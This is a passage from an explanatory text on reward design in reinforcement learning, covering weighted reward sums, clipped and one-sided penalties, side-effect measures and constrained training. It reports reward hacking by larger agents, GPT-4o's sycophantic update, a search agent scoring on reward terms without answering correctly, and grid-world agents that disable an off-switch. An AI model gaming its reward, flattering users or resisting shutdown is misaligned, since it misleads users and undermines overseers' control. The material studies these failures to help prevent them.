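An untrained policy crashes all the time, so a realistic collision penalty could teach it never to move. That is a possible defence of these weights, but the paper argues that designers can avoid this risk in other ways. They can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

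These results are calculated from assumed speeds and route lengths, and they leave out discounting, which nearly all of the papers used in training. They show which trade-offs the rewards permit, but the trained cars may have crashed far less often than the break-even rates suggest. The researchers also asked how the rewards were designed. All eight groups that described their process had written a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. This tests the weights only against shortcuts the agent has already found.

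### Wrong weights and more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when agents become better at finding shortcuts. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulation, they wrote a "true" reward representing what the designer wanted and one or more flawed versions, called proxies, making nine proxies in total. They trained each agent on a proxy, then scored it on the true reward. To vary capability, they changed the size of the neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the simulation.

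Larger networks often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of these, it fell sharply at a certain network size as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

In the clearest example, the agent controls cars that join a motorway from a side road. The true reward includes commuting time, but the proxy uses average speed instead. Agents with small neural networks let the cars merge, which slows the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stop the cars before they merge, so motorway traffic moves faster, but the passengers in the stopped cars never arrive.

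Suppose that ten cars would all drive at 20 metres per second if one of them merged. If that car stops instead, the other nine can drive at 25, and the average speed rises to 22.5. The gain for nine cars outweighs the complete loss for one within a single reward term.

In the COVID-19 simulation, one proxy included health and economic costs but left out political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger network scored well on both terms in the proxy. But the early restrictions were unpopular, which raised the political cost.

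In the delivery robot example, gradual improvement can suddenly change which policy is best. At w = 4, the careful policy scores 8, and a shortcut that delivers x parcels and breaks one vase scores x − 4. As the robot gets better at using the shortcut, x may rise smoothly from 11 to 13. Until x reaches 12, the careful policy is best and the robot breaks nothing, so nobody could predict the change from its breakage record. Above 12, the best policy breaks a vase on every shift.

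As the networks grew, the true reward fell for only one of the four proxies that had the right terms but the wrong weights, the one that penalised lane changes too little. It fell for four of the five proxies that measured the wrong thing or covered only part of the problem. Nine cases are too few to establish a general pattern, and network size is only one measure of capability. In Riverraid, when a proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first improved the true reward and then lowered it.

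Nor does a wrong reward always do harm. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded survival and penalised shooting, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew more skilfully, shot less and survived longer, and they gained points by passing checkpoints. (Some agents did exploit a bug that kept the plane still at the start of a level.)

This is the strongest causal evidence in this group of cases, because Pan and colleagues could vary capability while holding the reward fixed. But they chose the flawed rewards themselves, so five failures in nine is weak evidence of how often ordinary reward design fails.

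### GPT-4o and the added feedback signal

In language model training, the reward often includes imperfect estimates of what people will like. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a common pattern. Early in training, responses with a higher estimated reward are better. Later, training produces unfamiliar kinds of response for which the estimates are less reliable, and superficial signs of quality start to dominate the score.

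In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made its model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings in particular can favour agreeable answers.

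A weighted sum can produce this effect even if nobody lowers the weight on the primary signal. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on that signal, and a designer adds two terms that each favour the flattering answer by 0.15 after weighting. If the designer tests either term alone, the honest answer still scores 0.05 higher. With both terms in the reward, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, which the separate tests would not reveal.

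OpenAI's account fits this pattern but does not establish it. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not give the reward weights or the results of training without the new signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, concludes that OpenAI disclosed much about the decision to launch but less about how the sycophancy arose.

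### A search agent with five reward terms

Verma reports a case with more numbers. The agent was a language model with 4 billion parameters that answered questions by searching a collection of documents. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

- F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one
- a reward for grounding, meaning that words in the answer also appear in the retrieved passages
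- a penalty for the number of searches
- a penalty for repeated searches
- a penalty for malformed search requests

Only F1 depends on whether the answer is correct. An agent that searches once and copies a phrase from whatever it finds can score well on the other four terms even if its answer is wrong.

Verma measured accuracy by exact match, the share of questions outside the training set that the agent answered exactly right. Exact match averaged about 26.8% after 500 training steps but had fallen to about 19.9% after 1,000. At that point the training reward was about 0.50, grounding was about 88% and the agent made roughly one search per question. Training collapsed at step 1,302, with responses growing so long that the length limit cut them off. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

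Verma blames the reward's structure, because the agent could collect the other rewards without answering correctly, and concludes that adjusting the weights would only have moved the problem. The second collapse makes the length limit an unlikely cause. But the run doesn't show that a trade between terms caused the collapse, since another run that used F1 alone also collapsed, with the agent making many pointless searches. In a later comparison, a weighted sum without special protection for correctness performed worse than Verma's preferred design but didn't collapse.

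The fall in accuracy is closer to what we would expect from a trade between terms, but it could also have other causes, such as overfitting. Verma's timeline doesn't list F1 on the training questions separately, so we can't tell whether it kept rising there while accuracy fell on new questions, which would suggest overfitting.

The measurements are also uncertain. Verma reports that two tests of a later version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, for reasons still unresolved. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the reported 6.9-point fall. Verma also calculates that, given how much these runs typically vary, showing a 5-point difference between two training methods would take about 16 runs of each. This practitioner's report is useful and the failure it describes is plausible, but it did not test the cause in a controlled experiment.

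### How to detect the exchange

The search agent's total reward gave no sign that its accuracy was falling. The most basic safeguard is therefore to record every term separately, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend for evaluation. Verma adds that designers should look at how much each term changes the total, not just at its weight. A term with a weight of 0.1 that varies by 20 points between responses has twice the effect of one with a weight of 1 that varies by 1 point.

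Separate records of each reward term can't reveal a loss in something the reward leaves out. Political cost was not a term in the COVID-19 proxy, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not test for sycophancy. Its standard tests and user trials looked good, and only some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Designers therefore also need measures that training does not maximise, such as accuracy on held-out questions. Pan and colleagues suggest comparing each new policy with an older, trusted one, and they published test problems for methods that flag suspicious changes.

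Before training, a designer can write down a few outcomes whose order is obvious, such as a parked car and a crash, and calculate whether the reward ranks them correctly. The designer can then calculate indifference points to see how much risk the reward permits. Both checks cover only the trades that the designer thinks of.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes a test for unanticipated behaviour in a trained agent. The designer takes a recorded episode of the bad behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculates the return of each version. For the boat, this could mean comparing time spent circling in the lagoon with the same time spent racing. If the bad version scores higher, the reward has a loophole. If it scores lower, the agent has probably failed to learn the behaviour that already earns more reward, and the designer should look at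 the learning process before changing the exchange rate.

### Separate predictions for each term

Value decomposition can help to explain such failures of learning. Many algorithms learn a value function, which predicts the total future reward if the agent takes a given action in its current situation. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), train a separate value function for each reward term. For a weighted sum, the overall prediction Q is then the weighted sum of the separate ones:

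Q = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + wₙQₙ

They also measure each term's influence on the agent's decisions. They calculate the gradient of Q with respect to the action, with and without term i, and take the difference. Because Q is a weighted sum, this difference is wᵢ times the gradient of Qᵢ. A term can therefore have a large value but little influence if the agent receives about the same amount of it whatever it does.

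One of their tests used a simulated two-legged robot that earns a reward for moving forwards over difficult ground and a penalty for falling. Early in training the robot often stood still. The separate predictions showed almost no expected reward from moving forwards, and the influence measure showed that the penalty for falling dominated the robot's decisions. Random movements are far more likely to make the robot fall than walk, so it learned about the penalty long before it learned about the reward. The safety term outweighed the task term in this case, which is the reverse of what happened with the boat and the search agent.

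MacGlashan and colleagues then started the weight on falling at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1. Over ten runs, this significantly increased how far the robot moved during the first 200,000 training updates, compared with a constant weight of 1. The driving paper proposed the same remedy for agents that crash too often early in training, and this experiment supports it. Both versions ended with the same weight on falling, and the researchers note that their method eventually learned good policies for this task without the adjustment. The adjustment therefore corrected a problem in early learning rather than a flaw in how the reward ranked policies.

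A simple version of the method, with the extra predictions, did noticeably worse than the standard algorithm across eight simulated tasks. After two technical changes, one of which reduced conflicts between the updates for different terms, the method did slightly better than the standard algorithm overall.

MacGlashan and colleagues list several limits. The predictions are the agent's estimates and can be wrong. In one task, the agent sometimes predicted a positive total for a crash penalty that could only be zero or negative. The predictions also apply only to the current policy. If the delivery robot's predictions are eleven parcels and one broken vase, a designer can calculate that policy's score at w = 10, but not what the robot would do after further training with that weight. Finally, the method is most useful for algorithms that use a value function to help choose actions. GRPO, the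 language model method from the first section, learns no value function, so designers who use it have to rely mainly on separate records of each term.

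## Do clipped, one-sided penalties stop the trade?

A one-sided penalty gives an agent no credit for staying inside a limit, so careful behaviour at one moment can't offset a violation at another. But other reward terms can still offset the violation. The vase penalty in the first section was already one-sided, and the hasty robot still earned more total reward by delivering more parcels.

### Signed and one-sided penalties

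Let c be a quantity the designer wants to limit, such as speed, and let d be the limit. A signed penalty with weight w adds −w(c − d) to the reward. This term is negative when c is above the limit and positive when c is below it. A one-sided penalty adds −w[c − d]+, where [x]+ = max(0, x). It equals the signed penalty above the limit and is zero below it.

Suppose a delivery van drives through a 30 km/h zone at 20 km/h in the first time step and 40 km/h in the second. With w = 1, the signed penalty adds 10 points and then subtracts 10, so the total is 0, the same as for a van that stays at exactly 30 km/h. The one-sided penalty adds nothing in the first step and subtracts 10 in the second, so the total is −10 and the slow step doesn't cancel the speeding.

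With a fixed weight, a signed penalty doesn't really impose a limit at all. Over T time steps it adds up to

−w(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T) + wdT

If every episode has the same length, wdT is the same for all policies, so raising the limit from 30 to 50 doesn't change which policy is best. If the agent can influence episode length, wdT becomes a bonus for every extra step, and a van that stands still in the zone collects 30 points per step.

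Signed penalty terms can also add reward by accident. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) penalises a walking robot for the mechanical work of its motors, which depends on torque times joint speed. This product is negative when a motor brakes a joint, so subtracting it would add to the robot's reward. The researchers penalise its absolute value so that the policy can't earn reward by exploiting errors in how the simulator models contact.

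### Where to clip

A designer who adds up the van's speeds first and clips the total afterwards gets [(20 − 30) + (40 − 30)]+ = 0, and the cancellation is back. Clipping each step before adding gives 0 + 10 = 10. In general,

[x₁ + … + x_T]+ ≤ [x₁]+ + … + [x_T]+

and the two sides are equal only when the steps are all on the same side of the limit, counting a step exactly at the limit as either.

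*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) clips at each time step, squares the result and then sums over the steps. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) clips and squares each sample before averaging. Its policy proposes actions μ that should lie between −1 and 1, and the penalty is the average of ([|μ| − 1]+)². Suppose 99 proposed actions have a size of 0.5 and one has a size of 3. The average of |μ| − 1 is −0.475, which is well within the limit, but the average one-sided penalty is 0.04, all from the action of size 3. The paper gives this sensitivity to single violations as a reason for its choice, particularly when most samples lie well inside the bounds.

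Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, clip much later, after subtracting a budget from the expected total cost of an episode. Slow steps can therefore make up for fast ones and, as a later section discusses, mild episodes can make up for dangerous ones. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) clips at an intermediate stage, using the predicted total cost from each situation onward. A safe situation then can't offset a dangerous one, but steps within each prediction can still offset one another.

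The right level for clipping depends on the constraint. If the van has a fuel budget for the day, fuel saved in the morning can be used in the afternoon, so the penalty should be clipped on the day's total. Driving at 20 past one school doesn't protect the children outside the next one, so the penalty for breaking a speed limit should be clipped at every step.

### How large must the weight be?

The third section described a robot that drives at speed s, delivers 4s parcels per shift and breaks s²/4 vases on average. Suppose its owner tolerates an average of one broken vase per shift. With a one-sided penalty on that average, the return is

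4s − w[s²/4 − 1]+

Up to s = 2, the robot is within the limit, and more speed only adds parcels. Beyond s = 2, more speed adds parcels at a rate of 4 per unit of speed and penalties at a rate of ws/2, which equals w at the limit. If w is 4 or more, the penalty grows faster than the reward as soon as the robot passes the limit, so the best speed is exactly 2. If w is smaller, the best speed is above the limit, because the extra parcels at first outweigh the penalty, as before.

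| Weight w | Best policy, signed penalty | Best policy, one-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 parcels, 4 broken vases | 16 parcels, 4 broken vases |
| 4 | 8 parcels, 1 broken vase | 8 parcels, 1 broken vase |
| 8 | 4 parcels, 0.25 broken vases | 8 parcels, 1 broken vase |

The signed penalty meets the limit exactly only at w = 4. Any higher weight leads to over-compliance and fewer parcels. The one-sided penalty meets the limit exactly at w = 4 and at every higher weight, which is its main practical advantage.

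Optimisation theorists call such a penalty exact because a finite weight is enough to give it the same best solution as the constraint. The threshold is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier at the best solution, which is the rate at which the return would rise if the owner relaxed the limit. Here, the multiplier is 4 parcels per vase. Zhang and colleagues prove a version for reinforcement learning with several constraints. Each step of their method looks for the best new policy within all the budgets, and the one-sided penalty gives the same solutions once its weight is at least the largest multiplier.

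A penalty's ability to enforce the limit exactly depends on its sharp corner there. If the designer squares the excess, a violation of 0.1 vases counts as only 0.01, so a small violation is always worth a few parcels. In the robot example, a squared penalty with w = 4 leads to about 1.42 broken vases per shift, and w = 40 still leads to about 1.05. *CSPO* (2026) states the general rule that smooth penalties such as squares typically need an infinite weight to match the constraint, and that only certain penalties with corners are exact at a finite weight, under some further conditions.

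The threshold also has a simple form when the agent chooses between separate policies. A violating policy loses to the best compliant one if

w > (its extra task reward) / (its violation)

With a limit of no broken vases, this gives the same thresholds as in the first section, so the designer still has to anticipate shortcuts when the penalty is clipped. Improvements elsewhere also change the threshold. The better route planning from the third section raises the threshold in the speed example from 4 to 8, so a weight of 4 no longer enforces the limit.

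Nobody can calculate the threshold in realistic problems. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* describes the largest multiplier as intractable to estimate and uses a fixed weight of 5, which worked across its tasks. The guarantee no longer holds when the weight is too small.

An enormous weight would be the obvious answer, but it has costs. Training has to estimate how a new policy will behave from data that an older policy collected. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error from doing so grows in proportion to κm√δ, where κ is the penalty weight, m is the number of constraints and δ measures how far the policy has moved. They try two remedies, which are to raise the weight gradually up to a cap, or to rescale the advantages so that one fixed weight suits many tasks. They report stable learning over a wide range of weights in simulated tasks,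 such as one where the agent earns reward for moving in a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower zone. (The next section deals with weights that respond to the violations themselves.)

*CSPO* adds that large weights make updates noisier and can make the policy too cautious. A one-sided penalty doesn't reward over-compliance, but it can still cause caution when the policy doesn't fully control the outcome. Suppose the van aims for 28 km/h but, because of slopes and wind, drives at 23 or 33 with equal probability. It exceeds the 30 km/h limit by 3 half the time, so its average penalty is 1.5w. Aiming for 25 brings this to zero. With a very large weight and occasional strong gusts, the best target may be far below 30.

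### No signal inside the limit

When outcomes vary little, a one-sided penalty for exceeding 30 km/h is the same at 29 km/h as at 10, so a policy that never exceeds the limit in training doesn't learn where it is. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) argue in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this makes training unstable near the limit, because the penalty starts abruptly once the agent exceeds it.

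They propose to give a little credit back. Let x be the expected cost minus the limit. Above the limit their penalty is x, as before. Below the limit it is

α(e^(x/α) − 1)

This is negative, so it acts as a credit, but it never exceeds α in size. With α = 1, a policy 1 unit inside the limit earns a credit of 0.63, and one 3 units inside earns 0.95. The slope has no jump at the limit, and a policy already deep inside earns almost no extra credit by moving further in.

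The levelling off matters because unlimited credit can outweigh the task. Hazra and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond without falling in. If the credit for avoiding the water keeps growing, the robot may stay so far from the pond that it never reaches the rock.

Even limited credit reduces task reward. In the vase example at w = 8 and α = 1, the best policy delivers about 6.1 parcels and breaks 0.58 vases per shift, between the one-sided result (8 parcels and one vase) and the signed one (4 parcels and 0.25 vases). With several constraints, the credit also brings back some cancellation, because a large margin on battery use can offset almost one unit of excess breakage. Hazra and colleagues acknowledge that the credit may reduce task reward, and they derive a bound on the loss. They report a better balance of reward and safety on benchmarks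 than earlier methods achieved.

A designer can also keep the one-sided penalty and tighten the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* tightens its constraints by a safety margin, called a backoff. For the van, this could mean penalising every speed above 25 so that it rarely exceeds 30. The penalty then starts before the agent breaks the real limit, and the agent earns no credit for slowing below 25.

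### Side effects: count losses or count changes?

So far, the designer has known which quantity to limit. Researchers working on side effects study how to penalise damage that nobody listed in advance, and they have to make the same choice between signed, one-sided and two-sided measures.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure damage by the situations that an agent can no longer bring about. If a robot breaks a vase, every situation with that vase intact is out of reach. They write R(x; s) for the reachability of situation s from situation x, which is 0 if the agent can't get there and at most 1 if it can. They then compare the current situation x with a baseline b, the situation that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Their penalty, relative reachability, is the average of

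[R(b; s) − R(x; s)]+

over all situations s.

The one-sided penalty clips the change for each situation before averaging, so gains don't offset losses. Suppose there are ten situations, and an action makes two of them unreachable but opens up two others. The net change is zero, but the penalty is 2/10 = 0.2. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can control its future. If the agent replaced a dish of sushi with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, and a penalty on lost empowerment would then be zero even though the sushi was destroyed.

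Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count changes in both directions. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn on it after taking action a in situation s. The penalty is the sum of

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

If the ten situations above each had their own auxiliary reward, the two losses and the two gains would all count.

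Penalising an agent for gaining capability, as well as for losing it, can discourage it from avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that expects its operators to switch it off if it does nothing. Once it is off, it can't earn any reward, so avoiding shutdown raises its prospects on nearly every objective compared with doing nothing. A penalty that counts only losses is then zero and does not deter the agent from disabling the switch or hiding. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) similarly argues that penalising absolute change helps to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

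Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. In one, the episode ends before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables the off-switch. The full method left the switch alone and passed the other four tests. A version that counted only decreases also passed those four but disabled the switch. A version of the full method that learned without a model of its environment passed the same four tests. It disabled the switch because it compared outcomes only one step ahead and missed most of the delayed effect. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference between counting all changes and counting only decreases when their baseline was an agent that does nothing for the whole episode.

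Two-sided penalties did worse in another of their tests. A vase moves along a conveyor belt towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The baseline was again what happens if the agent does nothing for the whole episode, in which case the vase breaks. Under every two-sided penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because an intact vase differed from the baseline and kept adding to the penalty. Under a one-sided version of relative reachability that ignored travel time, the agent left the vase off the belt, because removing it put no situation out of reach. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, instead of for the whole episode, removed the problem for all versions.

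One-sided measures thus discourage destruction but not gaining power or options, while two-sided measures discourage both. Two-sided measures also discourage some useful work. For example, a robot would be penalized for building a ramp to reach another floor. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that such penalties can impede desirable change.

In both cases the agent can still accept a penalty in return for enough task reward, which is partly intended. Krakovna and colleagues want the penalty to stop an agent from breaking a vase to save a few steps, but not from breaking eggs when its task is to make an omelette. In Turner's grid worlds, reaching the goal usually gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary objective. The scaled penalty for this is λ, which leaves a net reward of 1 − λ. This is 0.33 at the default λ = 0.67, and above λ = 1 the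 agent never finishes. Both sets of experiments used tiny environments, and Krakovna and colleagues tuned the penalty weight separately for each one, so the results are better evidence about incentives than about how the methods would perform at scale.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Clipping does harm when a later change actually undoes an earlier one. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

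Suppose the bicycle starts 100 metres from the goal, moves to 90 metres away and then returns to 100. With one point per metre of progress, a signed reward adds 10 points for the approach and subtracts 10 for the retreat, for a total of 0. If the reward is clipped at zero, the same loop earns 10 points. A hundred such loops earn 1,000 points, while riding straight to the goal earns 100.

Driving the van slowly doesn't undo its speeding, but riding 10 metres away does undo 10 metres of progress. The cancellation is therefore correct here, even though the numbers are the same.

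Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general rule behind the potential-based rewards that the previous section mentioned. Choose a potential Φ, a number for each situation, such as minus the distance to the goal. For every move from s to s′, add the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. When these rewards are discounted and added over T steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

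γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start)

Without discounting, the total for any closed loop is therefore zero. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the extra reward sums to −Φ(start) whatever the agent does, so it can't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other form of extra reward on moves changes the best policy in some environment.

One-sided progress rewards don't always cause circling. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) trains a robot with a forward-progress term that clips the robot's speed to between 0 and 0.5 metres per second. On its own, this term does not penalize rolling backwards. But rocking back and forth earns only half as much as steady forward movement, because the robot spends half its time going the wrong way. The robot therefore has an incentive to rock only if rocking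 is easier than the task or can go on for longer.

### Clipping the total reward

Some designers clip the combined reward instead of a single term. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains four-legged robots on a weighted sum of nine terms. The main terms reward the robot for following a commanded velocity, and others penalise collisions, high torques and jerky movement. The episode ends if the robot's body touches the ground. The accompanying code, legged_gym, has an option that sets the total reward to zero at any step where it would be negative.

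Clipping each step's total reward at zero addresses a problem that arises early in training. An untrained agent stumbles, so its penalties exceed its rewards. If it loses 0.5 points per step, it loses 50 points over 100 steps but only 5 if it falls after 10, so falling early gives a higher return. With the clip, each of these steps scores 0, and ending the episode early has no advantage. The code clips the reward before adding any separate penalty for falling, so that penalty still applies.

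However, once the total is below zero, further violations don't lower the reward. For example, a step with a task reward of 1 scores 0 whether its penalties add up to 1.5 or 30. A robot also gets no credit for reducing its penalties from 30 to 1.5, so it has to get the total back above zero largely by chance.

Clipping can even rank a violent gait above a smooth one when the plain sum would do the reverse. Suppose the smooth gait scores 1 on each of two steps, and the violent one scores 3 on the first step and −5 on the second. The plain totals are 2 for the smooth gait and −2 for the violent one. Clipping negative scores to zero changes these totals to 2 and 3, so the violent gait wins. The robot can avoid most of the penalty by packing its violations into a few steps. This is the opposite of cancellation, because the loss on one step should have offset the gain on the other and did not.

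*Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* instead clips its total reward to between −50 and 50, which limits extreme values but leaves ordinary penalties unchanged. The robot therefore still has an incentive to end a bad episode early, which the designers counter with a 4-point penalty for falling. Ignoring discounting, a robot that expects to lose 0.1 points per step would still gain by falling if it had more than 40 steps left, or 0.8 seconds at this robot's control rate. Another remedy is a constant bonus for every step the robot stays upright. This preserves the differences between small and large violations, but if the bonus is too big, the robot may simply stand still.

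### A sum that is safe because one term is bounded

A plain weighted sum needs no clipping if the designer can show that no available trade leads to the wrong behaviour. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, provide an example from language models. They train a model to answer a question and to state its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared gap between q and that same 1 or 0:

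- correct answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- wrong answer: 0 − q²

The model could give up correctness for a better confidence score. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, gets 0.25.

To see whether this trade pays, let p be the probability that an answer is correct. The expected reward is

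p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

Its slope in q is 2(p − q), so the expected reward is highest at q = p, and the model does best to report its confidence honestly. Substituting q = p gives

p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p − p(1 − p) = p²

Since p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct. A deliberately wrong answer earns 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being correct earns 0.25 on average. The terms still trade against each other, but the gain in correctness always outweighs any loss on the Brier score.

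The logarithmic score, another standard measure of confidence, lacks this property. It charges −ln q for a correct answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Honest reporting is again best, and the expected reward becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

A deliberately wrong answer still earns 0, but one with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 ≈ −0.19. Any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right earns less than a deliberately wrong one.

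Damani and colleagues derive the general condition. Let λ be the weight on correctness, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the charges for stating confidence p when the answer turns out right and wrong. The model prefers more probable answers throughout if and only if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ

for every p. The left side is what the model saves on the confidence term by being wrong instead of right. For the Brier score it is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite weight is enough.

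Correctness therefore still needs enough weight even when the penalty is bounded. With the Brier score and λ = 0.5, an honest attempt with probability p of success has an expected reward of p² − 0.5p, so a deliberate error earns more whenever p is below 50%. A designer can fix the logarithmic score by allowing only confidences between 1% and 99%. A deliberate error can then reduce the penalty by at most ln 99, or about 4.6, so a weight of 4.6 on correctness is enough.

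The experiments mostly agree with the theory. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, Damani and colleagues' reward gave 62.1% accuracy, against 63.0% for a reward for correctness alone, and the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. When they took the model trained on correctness and continued training with the Brier score alone, its accuracy dropped to 0, and it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. This is expected from the formula, because without the correctness term the expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is as high when the model is certain to be wrong as when it is certain to be right.

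In a toy task built to test the logarithmic score, the model sees up to five draws from five options and predicts the next one. It can also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic score, the model soon chose the invalid answer nearly every time, and its accuracy was 0%. With the Brier score, accuracy reached 34.4%.

On HotpotQA, however, the model with the logarithmic score did not collapse and reached 59.5%. The researchers suggest that the outcome depends on the data and the model's size. In the toy task, the model had an obvious way to answer wrong on purpose, and most of its honest guesses were uncertain, which is when the incentive to do so is strongest. A reward can permit a bad trade even if the model doesn't learn to make it in a particular training run.

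The proof works because both terms concern a single answer and have known ranges, so the designer can compare the largest possible saving on one term with the value of the other. There is no such bound for the delivery robot because the number of parcels a future shortcut might bring is unknown.

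## Does turning a penalty into a constraint prevent the trade?

A constraint stops an agent from using extra reward to make up for violations beyond a set limit, but the agent can still accept violations in exchange for reward up to that limit. The usual training method still optimizes a weighted sum of reward and violations at every step, but the algorithm searches for a weight that meets the designer's limit instead of using one the designer chose.

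The standard formal model is the constrained MDP, and its basic reference is Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The model keeps the task reward separate from a cost, such as the number of broken vases. Let J_r(π) be the expected return of a policy π, and let J_c(π) be its expected total cost. The problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. If there are several costs, each has its own limit. A policy that meets all of them is called feasible.

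### A limit in place of a price

The robot from the third section drives at speed s, delivers 4s parcels per shift and breaks s²/4 vases on average. A fixed weight of 4 per vase and a limit of one vase per shift both lead it to choose speed 2, where it delivers 8 parcels and breaks one vase. If better route planning doubles its deliveries at every speed, the fixed weight leads it to break four vases. With the limit, it delivers 16 parcels but stays at speed 2 and still breaks one vase, as it would however much its deliveries improved.

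Within the limit, however, breaking vases doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so it will usually break as many as the limit allows. If the owner of the original robot sets the limit at four vases, the robot drives at speed 4, delivers 16 parcels and breaks four vases. Near that limit, breaking one more vase lets it deliver only about 2 more parcels. An owner who thinks a vase is worth 4 parcels would value this shift at 16 − 16 = 0, and a slower shift with 8 parcels and one broken vase at 8 − 4 = 4. A generous limit therefore permits bad trades that the right weight would prevent.

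### How Lagrangian training works

The most common way to train under a constraint combines reward and cost into one objective, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that is never negative. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and update the policy to increase J_r(π) − λJ_c(π). The remaining part of the Lagrangian, λd, is the same for every policy, so it has no effect on this step.
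2. Measure the policy's cost and change the multiplier to max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)), where η is a step size. A violation raises λ, and room to spare lowers it.

The careful and hasty policies from the first section illustrate how the multiplier works. The owner allows an average of 0.5 broken vases per shift. Training starts at λ = 2 with η = 0.8, and in each round the robot adopts whichever policy scores higher.

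| Round | λ | Careful: 8 | Hasty: 11 − λ | Broken vases | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 8 | 9.0 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 8 | 8.6 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 8 | 8.2 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 8 | 7.8 | 0 | 2.8 |

Round 5 repeats round 3, and from then on the multiplier oscillates around 3, the weight at which the two policies tie. The robot alternates between them, averaging 0.5 broken vases and 9.5 parcels, the most it can deliver within the limit. If it later finds the shortcut that lets it deliver 14 parcels but breaks one vase, the multiplier rises to around 6 without the designer adjusting it.

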